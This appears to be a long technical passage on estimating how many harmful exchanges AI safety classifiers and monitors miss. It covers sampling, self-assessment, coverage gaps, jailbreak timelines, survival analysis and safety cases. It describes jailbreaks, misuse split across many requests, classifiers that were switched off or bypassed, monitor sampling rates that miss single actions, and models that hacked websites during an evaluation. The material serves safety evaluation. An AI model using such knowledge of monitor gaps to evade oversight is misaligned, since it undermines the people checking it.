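The 67% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single miss in a sample of 2,000 unflagged exchanges. The 95% interval for the true rate of such misses runs from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. Among 990,000 unflagged exchanges, that is 13 to about 2,750 misses, so recall could be between roughly 27% and 99%. The sample of flagged exchanges adds much less uncertainty. If the number of misses were known to be 495, the interval for recall would be only 60% to 72%.

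Recall could be only 40% even if a sample of 2,000 contained no misses. The estimated recall would be 100%, but the sample would still be compatible with a harmful rate of about 3 in 2,000, which would mean nearly 1,500 misses.

Reviewing more exchanges narrows the range slowly. If reviewers read 40,000 unflagged exchanges and found 20 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 67%, with a range of about 57% to 77%. At a minute per exchange, the reading would take about 670 hours. Rarer harms require more reading, and low prevalence also reduces precision.

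Labelling mistakes matter more than usual here. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they would add about two false misses to the sample of 2,000. The estimated number of misses would triple, and estimated recall would fall from 67% to 40%. A second reviewer should therefore check every exchange that the first marks as harmful in either sample, which is only about 50 exchanges in this example.

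If the guard gives scores, reviewers can find more misses per hour by concentrating on exchanges just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged exchanges score in that range. Reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 20 harmful ones, which implies an estimated 400 misses among the 20,000. They also read 1,000 of the other 970,000 and find none. These results help in deciding whether to lower the threshold, but they don't raise the lower limit on recall, because the 970,000 exchanges with low scores could still contain about 2,900 misses. Recall would then be only 23%.

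### Using a second classifier to look for misses

A second detection method can find material that the first one cannot. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearinghouse NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploads with a list of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet on any list. With hash matching alone, Anthropic would have had no sign that it was missing the material behind those 2,018 reports.

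For text, the second method can be a language model, which can read far more exchanges than human reviewers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

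Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude's internal processing of the conversation is still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens. But the assessment comes too late to stop the reply.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so these figures measure how often two classifiers agree, and actual recall could be higher or lower.

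Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Nobody has measured how many of the other 200 it flags, so its recall could be anywhere from 62% (if it flags none) to 82% (if it flags all). If the stronger classifier had flagged only 500 and self-assessment still flagged 78% of those, the recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from 39% to 89%.

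The false-positive rate may have the same weakness. If the stronger classifier also determines which conversations count as harmless, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm, even though it is the kind of miss an operator wants to find. At a false-positive rate of 1%, few companies could read all the false alarms, so a good priority score matters as much as the flag.

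Operators can try to estimate what both classifiers miss from how much their catches overlap. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they catch, mark and release:

total harmful ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Suppose people confirm that guard A caught 640 harmful conversations, guard B caught 720, and both caught 576. The estimated total is then 800, and A's estimated recall is 80%. This works only if the guards' errors are independent. If both guards also missed 200 harmful conversations in a language neither handles well, the estimate would still be 800, but the real total would be 1,000 and A's real recall would be 64%. Two guards built on similar models probably miss many of the same conversations.

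In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that self-assessment relies on a model's report about itself. If a jailbreak got Claude to help, the same text is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it, and may work again. A small moderation model understands less of the context, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

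The objection is a good reason not to use self-assessment alone, but models can recognise harm in requests they have answered. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often answered requests it classified as harmful, although they asked for the classification separately.

The strongest evidence for self-assessment comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They also report that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. The misuse it found sets a minimum for the number of misses, but the total could be much larger.

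### Misuse spread over many requests

Reviewers can label every exchange correctly and still overlook an attack. Suppose somebody splits an attack on a company into 300 requests that each look like ordinary IT work. A reviewer who gets one of them in a random sample would reasonably mark it harmless. The estimated number of misses would be zero, even though the guard had let the whole attack through.

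Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5. To justify this, the company argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) that analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts.

Requests made with a stolen key, for example, look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The theft may become visible only when somebody compares the requests with the customer's usual traffic and sees, for instance, that an accounting firm's key is suddenly being used to write code at night.

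Many businesses didn't want Anthropic to hold their data, so it built a system that analyses conversations in cloud storage the customer controls. The system has been in public beta since November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, illustrates the need for it with an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a case for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in its own storage.

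Under this arrangement, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, so they can't estimate misses by labeling a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each customer would have to do that, and Anthropic would learn the result only if the customer shared it.

To measure misses of this kind, reviewers have to sample whole accounts and read several weeks of activity from each. Sampling accounts also addresses a problem in the earlier calculation, which treated exchanges as independent. If one person sent 400 of the 495 missed exchanges, a random sample of exchanges might contain several of them or none, and the calculated interval would be too narrow.

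Sampling accounts is slow, and serious misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a random sample of 500 accounts has only a 5% chance of including an attacker's. For misuse this rare, operators depend on investigators who follow specific leads.

### Evidence from investigations and outside reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. One espionage group used Claude to plan or carry out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

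These cases show that harmful use can continue for some time before anyone stops it. They can't provide a miss rate, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and nobody knows how many operations its investigators didn't find. Investigators may also have found some of these operations because a guard flagged them, in which case the guard classified them correctly but the response was slow.

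For a confirmed case, the operator can check what happened to the first harmful exchange. The guard may have passed it, flagged it without anyone acting on the flag, or never received it. Only an exchange that the guard passed counts as a miss in the recall calculation. If nobody acted on a flag, the remedy is faster review rather than a better guard.

The time between the first harmful exchange and the response is also worth recording. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, the attackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. An overnight check could have identified them only after they had the data.

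Investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Claude's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks of the period and the investigators may also have missed any operation that the safeguards missed.

Outsiders find some misses too. Anthropic lets security researchers submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Ordinary users can report harmful answers, though they are more likely to report an answer that upset them than one that helped them do something illegal. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for misses and how much they are paid, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the guard has got worse.

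An operator can also search old records again after learning what to look for. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

### Traffic that the guard never checks

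A recall estimate applies only to traffic that reaches the guard. The share of all harmful exchanges that the guard catches is

overall recall = share of harmful exchanges checked × recall on checked exchanges

If the guard with 67% recall checks 80% of the harmful exchanges, it catches only 54% of them overall.

Operators usually know what share of all traffic a guard checks. The guard checks the same share of harmful exchanges only if harm is equally common in checked and unchecked traffic. Suppose a guard has 90% recall on the 95% of traffic it checks. If harmful exchanges are spread evenly, it catches about 86% of them. If attackers find the unchecked route and send half of all harmful exchanges through it, the guard catches only 45%.

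Anthropic disclosed a large gap in its classifier coverage in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

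The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero, however well they had done in red-teaming. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful potential uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

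The review is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise dangerous biology, because it would miss any danger that Sonnet 5 can't recognise. Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts would have been a partial check. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could have ruled out a harmful rate above about 0.1%, but as many as 133,000 exchanges could still have been harmful. Searching with a strong classifier is a better way to find a few dangerous conversations among so many, though it cannot prove that none remain.

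The discovery had a larger effect on Anthropic's earlier safety assessment. The company had not considered the feedback platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026, and has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Thezvi agrees this is the right concern, and suspects that somebody who got past the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

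An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web, but the key had already worked for several weeks.

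Some gaps in coverage are deliberate, because checking everything costs too much. Thezvi's commentary gives the sampling rates Anthropic uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. One monitor checks 25% of exchanges in which common coding agents might take a consequential action. The rate is 0.2% for some other internal tool-use traffic.

The effect of sampling on misses depends on how often the harmful behaviour occurs. If a monitor has 90% recall and reads a random 25% of actions, it catches a single harmful action 22.5% of the time. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the monitor's chances of catching each one are independent, it catches at least one of them 92% of the time. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of catching at least one of the ten is less than 2%. Light sampling can therefore reveal a persistent problem but will nearly always miss a single disastrous action.

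Later stages of review can also filter out real misuse. Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the correct flags. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful actions and the filter keeps 40% of those, reviewers receive only 36% of the harmful actions that the monitor checked.

A silent trial would not have exposed the contractor gap if reviewers had drawn both samples from the guard's log, because the log didn't contain those exchanges. The samples should come from a record of every exchange the model answered, such as billing or server data. Operators can also compare the number of exchanges in that record with the number of guard verdicts every day. If the model answered 10 million exchanges and the guard has verdicts for only 9.6 million, operators need to track down the other 400,000.

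Operators can also plant test prompts by sending, through every route to the model, a few requests that the guard should certainly block. The routes include internal tools and contractors' accounts, and the test is repeated after each change to the system. A handful of prompts is too few to measure recall, but on the feedback platforms even one could have revealed that the biology classifiers were off.

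## Why early results do not settle long-run effectiveness

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a guard flags all 1,000 harmful items in a test. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.1% would get this perfect score 37% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. At a true miss rate of 0.3%, the chance of a perfect score falls to 5%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, and it follows from the chance of getting through *n* independent items without a miss:

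(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small miss rate *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This result is called the rule of three. The formula that Waibl and colleagues use gives a slightly higher limit, 0.38% for 1,000 items, because it allows a smaller chance of error.

A tester needs about 300,000 harmful items, with no misses, to show that a guard misses fewer than 1 in 100,000. A single miss raises the requirement to about 474,000. The 43,393 harmful prompts in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues would be far too few. The items also have to be independent. If a program generates 300,000 items from 300 templates, and the guard treats all items from a template alike, the test is equivalent to one with about 300 independent items. Even with no misses, it can only show that the miss rate is below about 1%.

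The rule also applies to hours of attack. If attackers succeed at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no success in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. Red-teamers spent just over 1,700 hours attacking the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ without a complete success, meaning detailed answers to all eight questions. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about one per 567 hours. At that rate, 100 people working 40 hours each would be expected to have about seven complete successes in total.

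An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a more neutral calculation isn't very reassuring either. If every miss rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that a guard with *n* clean results gets through the next *m* items without a miss is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 clean results, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is only about 50%. A tester with good reasons to expect a strong guard could start from a more favourable assumption and get a higher figure.

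### Why the failure rate changes

All these calculations assume that the future will be like the test. Suppose attackers spend 1,000 hours a month on a guard and at first find one universal jailbreak per 2,000 hours on average. There is a 61% chance that they find none in the first month. At a constant rate, they would find about three in six months. If their success rate doubled every month, they would find more than 30 in that time.

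Attackers' success rate can rise over time because they learn from each other, and a public launch lets far more people try than any red team includes. Early estimates of effectiveness therefore tend to be too optimistic. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. By 12 June, according to Anthropic, the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past them. This narrow jailbreak led to the export controls. Early estimates can also be too pessimistic. If people quickly find and report the easiest weaknesses and the company fixes them, later attackers may need longer.

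AI also makes attacks cheaper, so a cost estimate can become too high even if the guard stays the same. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco (2026) used a language model to write and revise attacks without a human expert. The attacks drew 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8, usually within one or two revisions. FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 for a universal jailbreak is a limit on the number of attempts, converted to dollars. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, the same search would cost $1,420.

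Early recall figures usually turn out too high as traffic changes, because developers build a guard for the content they already know. For example, the detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of jailbreaks missed more jailbreaks in later months. A policy change can bias the estimate in either direction, because a stricter policy turns some correctly allowed items into misses and a looser one turns some correct flags into false alarms.

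Replacing the guarded model can also change the miss rate in either direction. A probe has to be retrained for the new model, so Cunningham and colleagues' results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would no longer apply. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance in the tests that Davies described. Each miss may also do more harm, because a more capable model can give better help.

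Serious harm can take months to appear, and some of a guard model's misses are never discovered, so early estimates based on incidents are too optimistic. If a criminal project takes at least three months, a guard that blocks nothing will have a perfect record on that kind of harm for its first three months.

Guards can also improve, which would make an early estimate of the miss rate too high. For example, the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose steeply. Better base models help too. When Anthropic rebuilt the second stage of its cascade on a newer Claude Haiku model, the change cut compute use by a factor of three, so a strong classifier can check more traffic with the same compute.

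Patches can reduce misses while increasing false alarms. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An operator who updated only their estimate of the miss rate after such a patch would overestimate how much the guard had improved.

### Forecasting from the most extreme results

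A test with no failures can still show how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures among many more prompts than they test. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each prompt has some probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. If *p* is 0.001, the prompt will almost always look safe in a single trial, but about one answer in 1,000 will be harmful.

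To make a forecast, the tester first estimates *p* for every prompt in a sample, for instance by generating many answers to each. The tester then converts each *p* to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

and keeps the ten highest scores. For each of these, the tester works out what share of prompts scored at least as high, and fits a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of the shares. Extending the line to a share of 1 in *n* gives the score to expect from the worst of *n* prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics in which the highest values of many different distributions follow a few standard patterns.

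Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The fitted line puts *p* at 0.0001 for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.001 for the worst in 1,000. Between those two points, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
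| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

The most successful prompt in the test works about once in 1,000 tries. With 100,000 prompts, somebody would probably have one that works about once in 50 tries, and could resend it until it worked.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method based on the whole distribution of scores were too low 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

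Those forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term, such as the name of a required ingredient. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts held up well as the number of prompts grew, but the "later" prompts came from the same program as the early ones, and no attacker adapted to the model's replies. The method assumes that both conditions will hold in live use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts, and they did not test forecasts beyond 1,000 times the sample size.

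Jones and colleagues tested language models, so the method also needs some adaptation for guards. If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, it misses a given prompt either every time or never, which leaves no small probability to extrapolate. The method fits better when the guard checks the model's answers, because these vary. An operator could then measure how often each prompt gets a harmful answer through the whole system and track whether the highest of these rates is rising.

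### Measuring the time to failure

Survival analysis, a set of methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include testers who gave up, whereas an average over the successful testers leaves them out. Their results are "censored", meaning that researchers know they hadn't succeeded by a certain hour but not when they would have.

Suppose ten people attack a guard. Four give up after 10 hours, one succeeds after 20, two give up after 30, one succeeds after 40, and the other two stop later without success. Only two of the ten succeeded, or 20%. But six people were still trying at hour 20 and three at hour 40, so the estimated chance of holding out against one person for 40 hours is

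5/6 × 2/3 ≈ 56%

The estimated chance that a person breaks the guard within 40 hours is therefore 44%, more than twice the simple share. This assumes that the people who gave up would have done as well as those who stayed. If the people who gave up were less skilled, the estimate is too high for the group as a whole.

Long-run effectiveness depends on the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds if none has so far. The rule of three assumes a constant hazard, but survival models can let it change. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival models to AI agents by trying one attack strategy after another and estimating the chance that each new strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. It then compares hazards for the same harmful request under different conditions, such as when the attack is in another language. An evaluator could do the same with the guard on and off.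 A hazard ratio of 0.2 would mean that each strategy was about a fifth as likely to succeed with the guard on.

Survival models that give similar results within the period tested can give different forecasts beyond it. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies how long language models stay consistent during adversarial conversations, compares three kinds of survival model. In Cox models, a factor multiplies the hazard, so a guard might halve the risk of failure at every turn. In accelerated failure time models, a factor stretches or shortens the time to failure, so a guard might double that time. Random survival forests learn the pattern from the data without assuming either effect.

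*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many answers a tester would have to generate before a prompt produces an unsafe one. For many prompts this number is larger than the tester can check, so the paper predicts a lower bound and calibrates it to hold for a chosen share of prompts. According to the paper, standard estimates become invalid when an attacker keeps changing the prompt, because the probability of failure then changes too.

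A mixture of attackers can make the hazard appear to fall even if each attacker's chance of success stays the same. If 10 experts and 90 beginners attack a guard, the experts tend to succeed early, which leaves mostly beginners. The remaining group succeeds less often per hour, although the guard hasn't become stronger. An operator who extrapolated from that decline would underestimate how likely the next expert is to succeed.

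These papers analyse failures of models and agents in controlled tests, so they don't show how well the methods would predict when someone will break a deployed guard model. A developer could test this directly by publishing a forecast of when the next serious jailbreak will occur, then recording whether it came earlier or later than predicted.

### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

An operator who knows that a jailbreak takes 30 hours still doesn't know how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use the time a jailbreak takes to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

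The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests representing what someone would need for a particular kind of attack. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Real users can lose their accounts, but banning red-teamers would interrupt the work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer combines the adjusted curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* answers.

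The next step is to add this time to the project. If a person would use *Q* answers a day from an unguarded assistant, the time needed to use *r* answers with the guard on is

*r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)

The developer assumes that this person then has the same chance of success as someone who used the unguarded assistant for *r*/*Q* days. Experts estimate how many people attempt such an attack each year (*a*), how much damage a success would do (*D*), and how long people are willing to keep trying. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long attempts last, the expected damage per year is

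*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The risk due to the assistant is this figure minus the expected damage if the assistant did not exist.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. Each needs 40 answers, uses two a day, and has a 10% chance of success if they finish the work. The guard adds one day per answer.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attempts that last this long, per year | Expected successes per year |
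|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Guarded assistant | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Guarded assistant, universal jailbreak found in three days | 23 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The guard cuts successes due to the assistant from 0.48 to 0.08 a year. In the last row, the jailbreak works for all 40 answers and removes nearly all of this benefit. An average time per answer could hide this, so the developer needs the whole curve.

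Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that make the estimate too high rather than too low. Their model assumes that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, that AI matters only because it saves people time, and that a guard doesn't change which requests people make. Independence seems the hardest assumption to defend, because one shared jailbreak can help many people at once.

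The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set limit, and keeps red-teaming it afterwards. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because people still needed time to carry out their projects, so a response within one month would be quick enough.

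This simulation is the weakest part of the argument as a forecast. It assumes the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, and the three-month figure depends on example values that Clymer and colleagues chose. They call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and have not tested it against real incidents. They also leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days.

The Fable 5 case gives some idea of whether a month is a realistic repair time. Anthropic announced a classifier against the Amazon technique on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls. But it had suspended access to the model in the meantime, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the model had stayed available. The main advantage of Clymer and colleagues' method over a bare count of failures is that it makes the assumptions explicit, so an operator can replace them as evidence comes in.

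### When nobody has broken a guard

A guard that nobody has broken may be strong, or the people who attacked it may not have tried hard enough. The more skilled effort went into the test, the more strongly a clean record suggests that the guard is strong.

Suppose a strong guard fails on average once per 5,000 hours of skilled attack and a weak one once per 500. The strong guard has a 71% chance of surviving 1,700 skilled hours, and the weak one has a 3% chance, so survival is about 21 times as likely for the strong guard. But if only 170 of those hours involved real skill and the rest achieved nothing, the chances are 97% and 71%. Survival is then only 1.4 times as likely for the strong guard, which is very little evidence that a guard is strong.

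FAR.AI's leaderboard is evidence that some guards are strong. Its attacks failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the testers were clearly competent, since their attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update and considered them extremely strong.

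There is also good evidence that more effort would break many guards that have survived so far. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, although the bounty programme found none, and the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. FAR.AI's test was also incomplete, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks.

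Whether a guard counts as unbroken also depends on how a break is defined. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco reported 702 harmful answers from it that month. Both can be true because the answers came from many separate attacks. Anthropic's statement matters more to an operator worried about weapons projects that need dozens of answers, while Franco's count matters more to one worried about any single harmful answer.

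The best way to tell whether a guard is strong or testers haven't tried hard enough to break it is to increase the effort and track partial successes. If the best attack gets answers to two of eight questions after 200 hours, four after 500 and six after 1,000, testers will probably get all eight eventually. If the best result stays at two while skilled testers put in ten times as many hours, the guard is more likely to be strong.

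Developers can also plant flaws to test whether testers are able to find them. The developer secretly adds, for example, ten known flaws to copies of the guard, and testers attack the copies without knowing which have flaws. If they find nine, they would probably have found a real flaw of similar difficulty, so finding none in the actual guard is meaningful evidence that it has no such flaws. If they find only two, a clean result on the actual guard is not meaningful evidence. The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to judge in advance.

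Incentives affect how hard testers try. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for successful attacks, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders could gain from a successful launch. Testers should also have the same access as real attackers to online forums, black markets and other AI models. A report of 1,700 clean hours of testing is more convincing if it describes who the testers were and how they were paid.

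### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of guard, guarded model, policy, type of traffic and type of attacker. When one of these changes, the operator usually has to repeat only some of the tests.

| What changes | Results that no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The guarded model | Red-teaming results, and all results for a probe | Retrain the probe, reset its threshold, and repeat the red-teaming |
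| The guard's training, instructions or threshold | Recall, false-positive rate and red-teaming results | Run the labelled tests, then old and new attacks |
| The policy | Recall and false-positive rate in the affected categories | Relabel the items and run the guard again |
| Languages, tools or routes to the model | Coverage, and recall on the new traffic | Send planted prompts, then label a sample |
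| A working attack becomes public, or attacks become much cheaper | Estimates of the time or money needed to break the guard | Red-team with the new attack and variations of it |
| The share of traffic flagged moves outside its usual range | The threshold and the false-positive rate | Review samples of flagged and unflagged traffic |

Replacing the guarded model doesn't affect a separate input guard's recall on a fixed set of prompts, because the guard still reads the same text. But red-teaming results from the old model no longer apply, since the new model may answer attacks that the old one refused or couldn't follow.

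Results for one kind of harm or one company's model should not be assumed to hold for another. According to Davies, jailbreaks took the UK institute about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says the time varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. A guard's record on old categories of harm is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when an operator extends it to a new one.

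Red-teaming results also need an expiry date, because attackers improve even if the operator changes nothing. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release, but a jailbreak can appear at any time between releases. The operator can choose a maximum interval by estimating how long serious harm would take after a jailbreak appears, then subtracting the time needed for a repair:

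longest interval between tests = time from jailbreak to serious harm − time to fix the guard

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk exceeds the limit three months after the jailbreak and a repair takes one month, so the operator has to test at least every two months. This assumes every test finds the jailbreak. If a test finds it only half the time, monthly testing gives two chances to catch it and still misses it 25% of the time. For harm that takes only a few days, periodic testing is too slow, and the operator has to restrict the capability before anyone finds a jailbreak.
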